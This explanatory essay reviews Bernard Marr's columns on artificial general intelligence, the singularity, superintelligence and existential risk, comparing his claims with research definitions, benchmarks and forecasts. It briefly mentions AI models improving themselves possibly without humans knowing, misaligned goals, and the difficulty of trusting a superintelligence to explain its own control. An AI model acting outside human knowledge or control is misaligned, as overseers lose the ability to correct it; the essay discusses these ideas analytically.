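# Bernard Marr on artificial general intelligence, superintelligence and existential risk

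## Who Bernard Marr is and what he has written on these questions

Bernard Marr is a business author, consultant and columnist who explains technology to managers and general readers. Most of his work is about what companies can do now with data and artificial intelligence (AI). Since December 2014, he has also written at least fifteen columns that touch on whether machines will one day match human intelligence in every area, what would happen if they surpassed it, and whether they could end humanity. In these columns he mostly relays in plain words what researchers, philosophers and company heads think, and adds his own view, usually near the end.

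In the biography beside *What Is The Singularity And Are We There Yet?* (2026), Marr describes himself as a futurist and "influencer". He lists over 20 books, a regular column in Forbes and advisory work for well-known organisations, and says he has 5 million followers across social media and newsletters. The figure at the foot of the same page is 4 million, and the German version of the biography lists over 2 million social media followers plus 1 million newsletter subscribers. Presumably he wrote these at different times and never reconciled them. By any of these counts, his following is far larger than the readership of technical papers on AI risk.

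Marr came to the subject from company performance and data. When the World Economic Forum (WEF), which holds the annual Davos meeting, ran his earliest column on these questions in December 2014, the author's note described him as an expert in "strategy, performance management, analytics, KPIs and big data". (KPIs, or key performance indicators, are the numbers a firm uses to track how it is doing.) When the WEF ran the text again in July 2015, the note mentioned only big data and analytics.

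### The terms

Narrow AI is AI built for one task or a limited set of tasks, such as playing chess or spotting fraud. Marr also calls it weak or applied AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he also calls strong or general AI, is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, the researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term in a 2007 book, at the suggestion of Shane Legg, a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind. Goertzel wanted to distinguish AGI from systems that do well only in their own domain. Researchers have never agreed on a test for AGI.

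Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints a passage from 1965, before the term was in use, in which the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine would be better at it than people are and could build a better machine. He thought the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

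People in the field now use the term recursive self-improvement for the loop in Good's argument, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs still better AI. In *What happens when AI models can improve themselves?*, for the American broadcaster NPR, Donevan, Detrow and Yu (2026) describe models developing better models without human involvement, and potentially without humans knowing. The intelligence explosion is the very fast rise in machine intelligence that such a loop might cause. The loop wouldn't necessarily cause an explosion, because AI could help to build its successors and still improve at a modest pace.

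"Singularity" has the least settled meaning of these terms. Marr uses it for the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. Other writers emphasize the runaway process. Discover's *We Aren't Sure If (Or When) Artificial Intelligence Will Surpass the Human Mind* links the term to AGI repeatedly building smarter AGI until the result far exceeds human ability. Marr often doesn't distinguish between the two meanings.

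Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend and value. Misalignment is the failure to do so, and it can happen without a singularity or a superintelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a well-known sceptic about the singularity, treats "misaligned values" separately from the singularity in an essay on predictions about AI.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, written for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also includes disempowerment that is as severe and permanent as extinction. Mass unemployment or a flood of faked videos would not qualify unless the damage could never be undone. The distinction matters for reading Marr because he often lists ordinary and existential harms together.

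### The form he writes in

Marr usually writes columns of roughly 500 to 1,300 words. They often open with a film or a common fear (HAL 9000, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* each appear more than once). He then defines a term or two, makes a handful of points under headings and closes by urging the reader to prepare. Many titles include a number, such as five challenges or fifteen risks. He names the people and companies he quotes, but often doesn't say where or when they made the remark.

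Marr writes for people who make decisions in businesses. On his site, the columns about superintelligence sit among pieces on how Caterpillar uses AI in heavy industry, how to measure the return on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and which skills employers want. The short form is useful to these readers because a manager can learn in five minutes what AGI is supposed to be. But his numbered lists give each risk a paragraph or two, regardless of its likelihood or scale, so a dispute over copyright takes up about as much room as the loss of control over a superintelligence. To learn which of the two should worry them more, readers have to find a passing remark in which Marr ranks them.

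Some of Marr's posts are at least partly advertising. His site labels one column, on why faster workers have not made businesses more productive, as a "paid partnership" with the software company Atlassian. His columns on AGI, the singularity and superintelligence carry no such label. Still, he earns part of his living from the companies whose technology he writes about, and in 2026 he advised caution about claims from people who build and sell AI.

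### The columns in order

All the columns below are Marr's. Where only the date on his own website is known, the entry gives that date.

- December 2014: *Is artificial intelligence the biggest threat to jobs?*, for LinkedIn and the WEF, on machines replacing workers, with a brief turn to machines that outsmart people.
- About 2018, site date 2 July 2021: *Is Artificial Intelligence Dangerous?*, on six risks, misalignment among them.
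- Between late 2017 and mid-2021, site date 2 July 2021: *Is Artificial Intelligence (AI) A Threat To Humans?*, built around an interview with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014).
- Between late 2016 and mid-2021, site date 2 July 2021: *How Close Are We To Artificial General Intelligence*, on the many kinds of intelligence and on machine consciousness.
- Original date unknown, site date 2 July 2021: *What Is Strong (General) AI?*, on nine abilities that would mark out AGI.
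- 18 August 2021: *What Is The Next Level Of AI Technology?*, on the road from narrow to general AI, along with quantum computing and creative machines.
- 2 June 2023: *The 15 Biggest Risks Of Artificial Intelligence*, a long list with an AI arms race on it.
- 28 May 2024: *The Crucial Difference Between AI And AGI*, on what present systems cannot do.
- 8 July 2024: *Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence, Or Is It Just Hype?*, on the singularity and the people who doubt it.
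- 27 August 2024: *Where Will Artificial Intelligence Take Us In The Future?*, a playful set of scenes reaching a hundred years ahead.
- 11 November 2024: *Why Artificial Superintelligence Could Be Humanity's Final Invention*, on the promise and danger of ASI.
- 22 April 2025: *Beyond ChatGPT*, on five obstacles to AGI.
- 26 August 2025: *7 Terrifying AI Risks That Could Change The World*, a list that starts with jobs and ends with runaway AI.
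- 21 May 2026: *When Does AI Become Too Dangerous To Ignore?*, on present dangers and the warnings of Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic.
- 1 September 2026: *What Is The Singularity And Are We There Yet?*, on how the singularity differs from AGI and whether it has begun.

His site also advertises a column called *What Happens When AI Learns To Improve Itself?* It appears beside his previews of 2027, so it probably dates from late 2026.

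### The trouble with the dates

Four of the columns above are dated 2 July 2021 on Marr's site. He is unlikely to have published four separate columns on the nature and dangers of AI in one day. Most likely, he moved his site to a new system that summer and the system gave the old posts the date of the move. *Issues and Risks in Artificial Intelligence*, a reference list hosted at Charles Darwin University in Australia, supports this explanation. It includes another Marr post, on the negative impacts of AI, with the year 2019 and an older type of web address, so his posts were circulating well before the summer of 2021.

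The texts contain rough clues to when they were written. In the column on six risks, Marr writes that investigations into Cambridge Analytica are "still underway". That firm's use of Facebook data became a scandal in March 2018, so he probably wrote the column that year. In the Bostrom interview, Marr looks back on the 2016 American election and warns of deepfakes, a word that came into use at the end of 2017. The column on how close AGI is mentions Google Home, a speaker that went on sale in late 2016, so Marr cannot have finished it much earlier than that. The nine-examples column has no clue as good as these.

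Misdating these columns by even a few years matters because they contain forecasts. In the six-risks piece, Marr quotes Elon Musk's view that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most. Counting from the 2021 date on the page gives 2026 to 2031, but Musk posted the comment in November 2014, so his ten years ended in 2024. The dating problem also affects any sentence in these four columns that begins with "today". When Marr writes that narrow AI is the only kind in existence, he is describing the technology of 2021 at the latest, and possibly that of several years earlier.

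The dates from 2024 onward in the list above may be slightly late, because Marr's newer columns tend to reach his own site days or weeks after Forbes runs them. A site hosted by Stanford University catalogued Marr (2023) as a Forbes piece of 2 June. That date is consistent with Marr's statement in the column that more than a thousand technology researchers and leaders have "recently" called for a pause in the development of advanced AI, since their open letter came out in March 2023. By May 2026 Marr put the number of signatures at over 33,000.

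### How the columns travel

Many people come across Marr's columns somewhere other than Forbes or his own site. UNILAD Tech, a popular technology news site, turned two of them into stories with more frightening headlines. The Stanford-hosted catalogue belongs to the Millennium Alliance for Humanity and the Biosphere, a network concerned with threats to civilisation. The alliance reproduced the opening of the 2023 column and linked to the rest. Stanford's name in the web address may make the piece seem more authoritative, but the alliance states that the views are the author's, and the WEF attached a similar disclaimer to the 2014 column. The Charles Darwin University reference list places Marr's post directly above an article by David Parnas in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, without distinguishing between the two kinds of source.

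The Lifeboat Foundation, a group devoted to existential risks, reposted an excerpt from Marr's six-risks column under the title *Is Artificial Intelligence Dangerous?* The excerpt opens with misalignment, giving it more prominence than in the original, where Marr discusses it only after autonomous weapons, social manipulation and surveillance. His example of a car that obeys an order to reach the airport as fast as possible and leaves a trail of accidents illustrates misalignment well, but it is hardly an existential risk.

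His own headlines can also be more alarming than his text. The clearest case is *7 Terrifying AI Risks That Could Change The World*, which has the same headline on his own site, so it can't be attributed to a republisher. Marr discusses jobs, environmental harm, surveillance, weapons, intellectual property and misinformation before turning to AI that harms people of its own accord. He grants that this last danger may seem "more distant and perhaps fanciful" than some of the others, but adds that no one can ignore it. He ends by telling readers that fear is not a strategy and recommending safeguards and governance. His opening is more alarming, suggesting that anyone who isn't at least a little worried must be very brave, very stupid or lying. OODA Loop, a technology and security news service, picked up that opening in its own item, also titled *7 Terrifying AI Risks That Could Change The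 World*.

The 2014 column, by contrast, is more alarming than its headlines. The WEF published the same text twice, first under a headline asking whether AI was the biggest threat to jobs and then, in July 2015, as *What impact will artificial intelligence have on our jobs?* In the second paragraph Marr calls the replacement of workers by machines "a real threat to society and the human race", and he closes with T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending in a whimper. But nearly everything in between is about employment: robots at the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, transactions between computers with no worker involved, and the need for better education and training.

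## What Marr says artificial general intelligence is and what it still lacks

### His definition

In the four columns that deal mainly with AGI, Marr starts from the ability to do human tasks. *What Is Strong (General) AI?* gives the broadest version, in which general AI could accomplish any task a human can, from composing music to logistics. *The Crucial Difference Between AI And AGI* (May 2024) limits this to intellectual tasks. *Beyond ChatGPT* (April 2025) returns to "virtually any task" and uses the example of Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who could learn to do any job.

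Taken literally, this is a very high bar, because no one person can do everything that humans can do. Most surgeons, for example, can't tune a piano. Marr never explains whether he means the skills of one typical adult or those of all humanity combined.

Marr also expects artificial general intelligence to have more than task ability, though the additional requirements vary from column to column. Three of the four columns include emotional awareness. *How Close Are We To Artificial General Intelligence* treats it as a form of intelligence in its own right, since the brain has to analyse information to work out what someone feels. He thinks creativity depends on it too. The column also includes the physical skill of athletes and craftsmen, meaning dexterity, hand-eye coordination and spatial awareness. Common sense is one of the nine abilities in the strong AI column, and in 2025 he names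 it as an obstacle.

The last thing Marr says AI still lacks is real understanding. In the 2024 column he writes that generative AI often works "without a true understanding" of what it produces, and he offers its hallucinations (confident false statements) as evidence. Hallucinations show that a system is unreliable, but whether they show that it understands nothing depends on what understanding is, which Marr doesn't define.

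Some of the distinctions Marr draws between narrow and general AI don't actually separate the two. He writes that narrow AI classifies data while general AI will use "clustering and association". But clustering, which means sorting data into groups without labelled examples, is an ordinary technique. In the 2024 column, Marr himself describes marketers using this kind of software to group their customers.

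### Two research definitions

Researchers who want to measure progress towards AGI have had to define it more exactly. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. They think many earlier ideas of AGI best match the level they call "Competent AGI". A system at this level does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT one level lower, as "Emerging AGI", because it covered a wide range of tasks but did most of them only about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better.

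*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI systems on ten areas of ability, worth 10 points each, from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, using adapted versions of the tests psychologists give people. A system must score 100% to count as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so the 57% score doesn't show how its models perform in late 2026.

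The same system could meet one definition but not the other. Morris and colleagues allow for weak spots because people have them too. Hendrycks and colleagues don't, and they warn that a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia.

Neither group requires bodily skill. Both include the social side of intelligence, but they treat it as a testable ability rather than a capacity for feeling. Hendrycks and colleagues give 2 points for theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person knows or believes. One of their questions is whether a shopper who picks up a sealed can of crisps is likely to know that the crisps are mouldy. GPT-4 got neither point and GPT-5 got both. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to the levels paper, lists social cognition as one of ten faculties that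 an AGI would need.

The larger disagreement with Marr is over whether AGI requires real understanding. In both Google DeepMind papers, the criterion is what a system can do, regardless of how it does it, and the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues use also measure performance. Marr wants machines that "truly understand humans" instead of simulating understanding. By his standard, a system could pass every test and still not be AGI, and he does not say what observation would show whether it truly understands.

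He also expects AGI to work without human intervention. The research definitions are less clear on this point. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, criticizes the well-educated-adult standard for not specifying whether a system that acts only when prompted would qualify.

### Common sense and transfer of learning

In the 2025 column, Marr lists five obstacles to AGI, beginning with common sense and intuition, which he calls "still exclusively human". He argues that people build a mental map of the world from all their senses and experiences, while machines get a thinner, digital version. He imagines an AI that watches videos of birds. It may learn their size, species and behaviour, but it is unlikely to realise that studying birds could lead to a flying machine. This is a strange test of common sense, because almost no one who watches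 birds has invented a flying machine either.

Marr's claim was already out of date for everyday common sense. Hendrycks and colleagues test common sense with questions such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, or whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. GPT-4, released two years before Marr made the claim, got full marks.

Marr has a better case when physical tasks require common sense. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes an October 2026 test in which leading AI models controlled simulated robots. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it so awkwardly that the lift failed. When the testers told it to grip the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both arms. It could identify the pot and make the movement, but it didn't connect the two without a hint that few cooks would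 need.

The second obstacle is transfer, which means using knowledge from one task in another. Marr's example is a medical chatbot that can analyse scans, question patients and prescribe treatment but is "clueless" about a broken refrigerator. He writes that a human doctor might apply the same diagnostic reasoning to the fridge.

Whether he is right depends on the kind of chatbot. If it is a program that takes in scans and lists possible findings, nobody can even ask it about a fridge. If a company has instead taken a general language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which learns from enormous amounts of text) and instructed it to discuss only medicine, the chatbot won't answer the question, although the underlying model probably could have.

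An unrestricted general model, by contrast, is trained on text about both kidneys and compressors. By April 2025, a user could discuss a rash with such a model and then, in the same conversation, get help with a fridge, including a question about whether it was humming and a suggestion to check the door seal. The model needed no retraining in between. Marr, though, treats his example as true of AI in general, which he says cannot solve problems "beyond those it was explicitly trained to solve". Morris and colleagues had classed ChatGPT as a general system 19 months earlier.

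Marr could fairly object that a model which has read repair manuals isn't transferring anything, but the doctor in his example presumably has some experience with fridges too. A proper test needs a problem that is new to whoever attempts it. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to be such a test. It puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the goal and the rules by acting. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up in September 2026, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.

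Both scores are hard to reconcile with a machine that can do only what it was trained for. The gap between them suggests that memory limited the model more than reasoning did. 吴 (2026) adds in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that ARC Prize, which runs the test, does not claim that Astra is AGI.

AI still has a weakness close to the one Marr describes. A person who fixes one fridge will be quicker with the next, but GPT-5 kept nothing from a conversation after it ended unless someone gave it notes or a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they can make a system look more general than it is.

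### The physical world

Marr calls his third obstacle the "phygital divide". People have senses that evolved over millions of years and hands and feet they can adapt to almost anything, while machines depend on the sensors and connections their makers give them. Marr counts access to other computer systems as part of the same problem and mentions Operator, an early OpenAI tool that navigated websites visually.

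This was probably his strongest point in April 2025, and it held for more than a year afterwards. On the common index in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the relative capability of the best robot-control systems grew 2.4-fold between August 2025 and August 2026, then more than ninefold in the following three months. General language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Playground adds that robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

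*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) shows most clearly what these models can and can't do. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could then keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes in which the room, the lighting and the details of the task had changed.

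GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came next with 43. Astra made no mistakes on tasks with a toy piano and an abacus, or on one that required fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

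These results partly support Marr, because handling plates and cloth is the sort of bodily skill he meant, and the models mostly lack it. But the results also undercut him by showing transfer across the divide he describes. Nobody designed the models to operate robots, yet they applied what they learned in practice to rooms they had never seen.

How a model connects to its robot also matters a great deal. In experiments from earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly and did much better when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. There is less evidence from tests on real hardware. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes an OpenAI employee giving Astra a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth version of the painting was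 strikingly good, but painting doesn't test whether a model can handle objects that slip or break, such as wet plates.

Marr may also overrate the need for human-like senses. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's creator says he expected inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Robots at the company Physical Intelligence did both by sight alone after training on more video demonstrations.

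AI now performs digital tasks far better than Operator did. GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, according to 吴. It scores only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office routines.

### Scale and trust

The fourth obstacle is the cost of building and running AGI. Marr expects it to need orders of magnitude more processing power than was available in 2025, and he doubts that investors will pay unless earlier AI products earn a return. He also reports that some experts see diminishing returns from adding data and computing power. Developers had turned to models that reason at length before they answer, which moves part of the cost from training to use. (He calls OpenAI's versions the "Omni series", apparently mixing up GPT-4o, where the "o" stands for "omni", with the reasoning models o1 and o3.)

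The money and energy problems are real, but nobody can check the claim about orders of magnitude, because nobody knows how much computing AGI needs. In the strong AI column, Marr makes the estimate look firmer than it is by citing Japan's K supercomputer, which took 40 minutes to simulate one second of neural activity with about 82,000 processors. That would matter if copying the brain were the only way to reach AGI, and Marr does write that understanding the brain thoroughly will be essential. Morris and colleagues disagree, pointing out that today's language models succeed without learning as people do.

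Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 more than twice the total score of GPT-4, but scored both at zero for long-term memory. If that pattern holds, more computing power could improve most abilities and still leave a gap that only a change of design would close.

Marr calls the fifth obstacle, trust, non-technological. He asks whether people would accept machines as the most capable entities on the planet when even experts can't see how those machines reach their decisions. He argues that AGI would have to be far more explainable and accountable than current systems for society to let it make decisions.

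That is a reason why people might refuse to use AGI, not a reason why it doesn't exist. Morris and colleagues deliberately count a system as AGI once it has shown it can do the tasks, even if law, ethics or public opinion keeps it in the laboratory. People may also use AGI before they trust it. One of Marr's later columns is titled *The AI Agent Boom Has A Trust Problem*, and there could be no such boom if companies had waited until they trusted the agents.

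### The "small step of logic" to consciousness

In the strong AI column Marr makes consciousness a condition of AGI: machines must be self-aware, and they will "act, feel, respond and think just like humans". He gives no reason there. The argument is in *How Close Are We To Artificial General Intelligence*, where Marr calls it "only a small step of logic" to assume that machines will one day be conscious. Set out in order, it runs like this:

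1. Consciousness arises when a biological brain interprets a flood of sensory input and somehow concludes that it exists.
2. Machines can take in and process ever broader streams of data.
3. Science has no evidence that people are anything more than mechanisms themselves, and brains, too, run on electricity.
4. So machines will one day, perhaps soon, have some such experience, and people will have no sound ground for denying it when a machine reports it.

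In a religious version of the argument, Marr says that if God made people, they are already a kind of artificial intelligence and have little basis for denying that a machine they made is sentient.

Marr's conclusion goes further than his premises support. His first premise is about biological brains, so he needs the third to extend it to machines. But a lack of evidence against mechanism shows at most that a conscious machine is possible, not that one is likely or coming soon. The main gap is that Marr writes "somehow" instead of explaining what would turn a machine's information about itself into an experience. A phone can report its model number and battery level, but nobody supposes that it feels anything. He makes a similar leap when he writes that game-playing programs have shown signs of "developing a desire to win", since a program can raise its score without wanting anything.

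There is also good reason to doubt a machine's own report that it is conscious. Language models learn from text in which people often describe their inner lives, so a model can produce the sentence "I am conscious" whether or not it is true.

The main objection is that intelligence and consciousness can exist without each other. A newborn baby can't plan or reason, yet hardly anyone doubts that it feels pain. Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, above the world's best scientists at that task, but its skill is no evidence that it is conscious. They leave consciousness out of their definition for this reason and because scientists don't agree on how to detect it in a machine. The objection means that tests of ability can't show whether a machine is conscious.

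Marr may have listed consciousness among the things AGI needs because he uses "strong AI" as another name for AGI. When the philosopher John Searle wrote about strong AI in 1980, he meant the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind. Marr's columns of 2024 and 2025 no longer list consciousness as something AGI needs, and he doesn't say why.

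## What he says about the singularity and superintelligence, and when they might come

Marr treats AGI as a milestone on the way to superintelligence, meaning machines that outdo people at everything. He wrote about superintelligence twice in 2024. In July he wasn't sure it would ever come, but by November he thought it was probably inevitable.

### The case for a singularity

In *Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence, Or Is It Just Hype?* (July 2024), Marr starts with the believers' argument that once machines can learn for themselves, they will "inevitably" overtake people at some point on every measure of intelligence. Computers surpassed people at memory and calculation long ago, and Marr thinks newer systems are gaining in language, creativity and reasoning. A smarter AI can then design a still smarter one without human help, so progress compounds. Nobody can predict what follows. The machines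 might not act in human interests, or they might cure cancer, repair the environment and make people immortal.

The weak point in the argument is the word "inevitably". A chess program that learns by playing against itself gets very good at chess but never learns anything else. The argument works only if machines become good at AI research in particular. Brooks is a sceptic, but his description of the singularity is more exact than Marr's here because it starts from a machine that is better than people at AI research.

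Even a machine like that might not set off an explosion. Suppose it needs a year to build its successor. If each generation builds the next in half the time, the waits are twelve months, six months, three months and so on, and the total never exceeds two years, however many generations there are. If every generation instead takes a year and is twice as capable as the one before, growth is exponential, as it was for computer chips for decades without any explosion. And if each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress can slow even with no people involved. Marr writes that machine intelligence could accelerate "exponentially", but he seems to mean the first, runaway case.

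Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines two possible bottlenecks in the loop. A fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once. Training a new model can also take months, and if it always took three, there could be at most four generations a year. Forethought's researchers conclude that these bottlenecks would slow progress but might not prevent an explosion, because better algorithms have historically made experiments and training more efficient. It is still uncertain whether algorithms would keep improving fast enough.

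Marr credits the science fiction author Vernor Vinge with popularising the singularity in the 1990s. Vinge, who also taught computer science, made his case in the 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. According to the summary in A Medley of Potpourri's *Intelligence explosion* (2018), he thought a superintelligence would keep upgrading itself and that its arrival would end the human era. Vinge also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, but Marr leaves out these dates.

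### Kurzweil, Brooks and Pinker on the date

In July, Marr relays three opinions and gives no date of his own. He reports only one of the three more or less accurately, judging by the person's own words.

Marr writes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil expects the singularity "between 2029 and 2045". These are Kurzweil's dates for two different events. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), he predicts that by 2029 computers will match and then quickly exceed people in the areas where people are still ahead. By 2045, he expects the intelligence of civilisation to have grown a billion-fold, according to a quotation in Supply Chain Today's *Scientist explains self improving artificial intelligence*. That is about thirty doublings, or one roughly every six months for the sixteen years between the two dates.

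Marr describes the singularity as the point when people start to share the planet with smarter entities. By that definition, Kurzweil's date for the singularity is about 2029, and his 2045 date is for a far bigger change. Kurzweil's billion-fold figure also counts human and machine intelligence together, because he expects people to merge with AI. He told IEEE Spectrum that the machines will eventually go inside human bodies and brains, whereas Marr describes people living alongside them.

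Marr gets Rodney Brooks's timescale about right but his reason wrong. He says that Brooks and others think the computing power for a "super-human internet" (he presumably meant "intelligence") is still centuries away. *Human-level AI always 25 years away* (Wei, 2014) quotes Brooks calling it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". In 2017 Brooks told IEEE Spectrum that machines as intelligent and conscious as people were well over a hundred years off. A year later he gave the writer Martin Ford a date of 2200 for AGI, but stressed that it was only a guess.

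But Brooks's argument is that nobody knows how to build programs that could do AI research and rewrite their own code, and it doesn't rest on computing power. He wrote in 2017 that having a lot of computing power would not mean anyone was close to building them. He told Ford that AI systems had no memory of living from one day to the next and no sense of working towards a long-term goal, and that research on these problems had made little progress since the 1990s. A manager who read only Marr's version might conclude that the singularity depends on how many data centres companies build, which Brooks does not believe.

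Brooks's actual reason is now partly out of date. His evidence in 2017 was that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. That was a fair test of whether AI could soon improve itself, and AI systems now pass it easily. His point about memory is better supported, since GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage.

Brooks has also kept his long timescale. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, an update from the summer of 2026, he still says that before 2050 no robot will understand its own existence, or other people's, as a six-year-old does, and that none will seem as intelligent and faithful as a dog before 2048. He could be right about both and still fail to foresee an intelligence explosion, because an AI in a data centre could design better AI without these qualities.

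The third opinion comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that the singularity will ever happen. Marr reports him as saying that people's ability to imagine it is no evidence that it is possible. This is close to what Pinker said, but his remark dates from June 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's special report on the singularity. His examples were jet packs and domed cities, which futurists promised in his childhood but which never came. Pinker was not the only sceptic, and Zorpette (2008) introduced the same report, in *Waiting for the Rapture*, by recalling the singularity's nickname, "the rapture of the geeks".

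Marr doesn't date the remark, and he puts it just before a paragraph about ChatGPT, so a reader could easily think that Pinker had seen ChatGPT and remained unimpressed. The remark is also narrower than it looks. Being able to imagine something isn't evidence for or against its happening, and by 2024 the believers could point to working systems. Pinker added that sheer processing power doesn't magically solve problems. Both of the sceptics Marr names therefore think that more computing power would not be enough, but Marr doesn't attribute that view to either of them.

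His choice of experts also leaves out moderate forecasts. In 2018, Ford asked 23 AI experts for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of AGI, and 18 gave a guess. According to the extract from Ford's book that Packt publishes, Kurzweil's 2029 was the earliest and Brooks's 2200 the latest. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) quotes Brooks calling Kurzweil's date "nonsense". More moderate forecasts were easy to find. In IEEE Spectrum in 2017, the psychologist Gary Marcus thought it could take 20 to 50 years for machines to read and reason about new situations as fluently as people, and Nick Bostrom found human-level AI credible within "a small number of decades".

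### The final invention

*Why Artificial Superintelligence Could Be Humanity's Final Invention* (November 2024) has less argument and more wonder. Marr says leading researchers believe that superintelligence could arrive "within our lifetimes". It would run at digital speed and might solve complex problems millions of times faster than people. He imagines it reading every scientific paper in an afternoon, or working on climate change while everyone is asleep. He says it could cure diseases, reverse ageing, stop global warming and explain the mysteries of quantum physics.

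He then writes that "this recursive self-improvement" could trigger an intelligence explosion, but nothing he has just described is self-improvement. Reading a million papers in an afternoon doesn't change a machine unless it uses what it has read to redesign itself, and Marr leaves out this most important step.

Speed would also help much more with some of the promised benefits than with others. A superintelligence might design a drug against ageing in seconds, but somebody would still have to give it to people and wait to see whether they lived longer. Much of the work on global warming is building things and getting governments to agree. Quantum physics is probably Marr's strongest example, at least where what's missing is a theory rather than an experiment.

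Marr calls superintelligence "the next step" after AGI but doesn't say how long that step would take. An article in Scientific American says it might be short. Advanced models have already learned from more science and literature than any person could read. If they could also reason flexibly in every field and apply that skill to their own code and training, they might be close to superintelligence. The article also mentions researchers who think that flexible reasoning itself will take longer to achieve than people expect.

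The idea in Marr's title comes from I. J. Good, though Marr doesn't name him in the column. Good was a wartime codebreaker with Alan Turing, who by 1951 was predicting that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) traces Good's argument back to 1959. The famous version, about a machine that designs better machines, is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

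An article on Gizmodo describes this as a simple and elegant proof. It is a good argument about what such a machine could do, but it can't show that anyone will build one. Good had to argue for that separately. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, which didn't happen. He also thought that its designers would first need to understand more about the human brain or human thought. The companies behind today's language models mostly built them without that understanding.

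Roberts (2026), in *AI*, quotes the sentence behind Marr's title in full. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it was obedient enough to explain to people how they could control it. Good meant that people would no longer need to invent, because the machine would do it for them and do it better.

Marr ends by asking whether superintelligence will be humanity's "greatest achievement or its last invention", which turns Good's phrase into a threat by treating the two as opposites. Good thought the machine would be both, provided that people stayed in control. Marr's meaning is closer to that of the journalist James Barrat, whose book *Our Final Invention* (2013) is about AI and the end of the human era. Good later took the darker view too. He began his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent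 machine early, but Barrat found a note from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

Good's condition is odd because it relies on the machine itself to explain how to control it, so people would have to trust its answer before they could check it. Marr raises a modern form of this worry when he asks how a system that can rewrite its own code could be kept to human values.

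### From "if" to "likely inevitable"

In July Marr wrote that it was "far from certain when, or indeed if, the singularity will occur". In November he wrote that the path to superintelligence "isn't predetermined, but it's likely inevitable". He doesn't mention the earlier column or cite any event from the four months in between.

The different terms can't explain the change, because nobody could build a superintelligence without first passing the singularity as Marr defines it. The singularity must therefore be at least as likely as superintelligence, so if superintelligence is probably inevitable, there is little reason to say "if" about the singularity.

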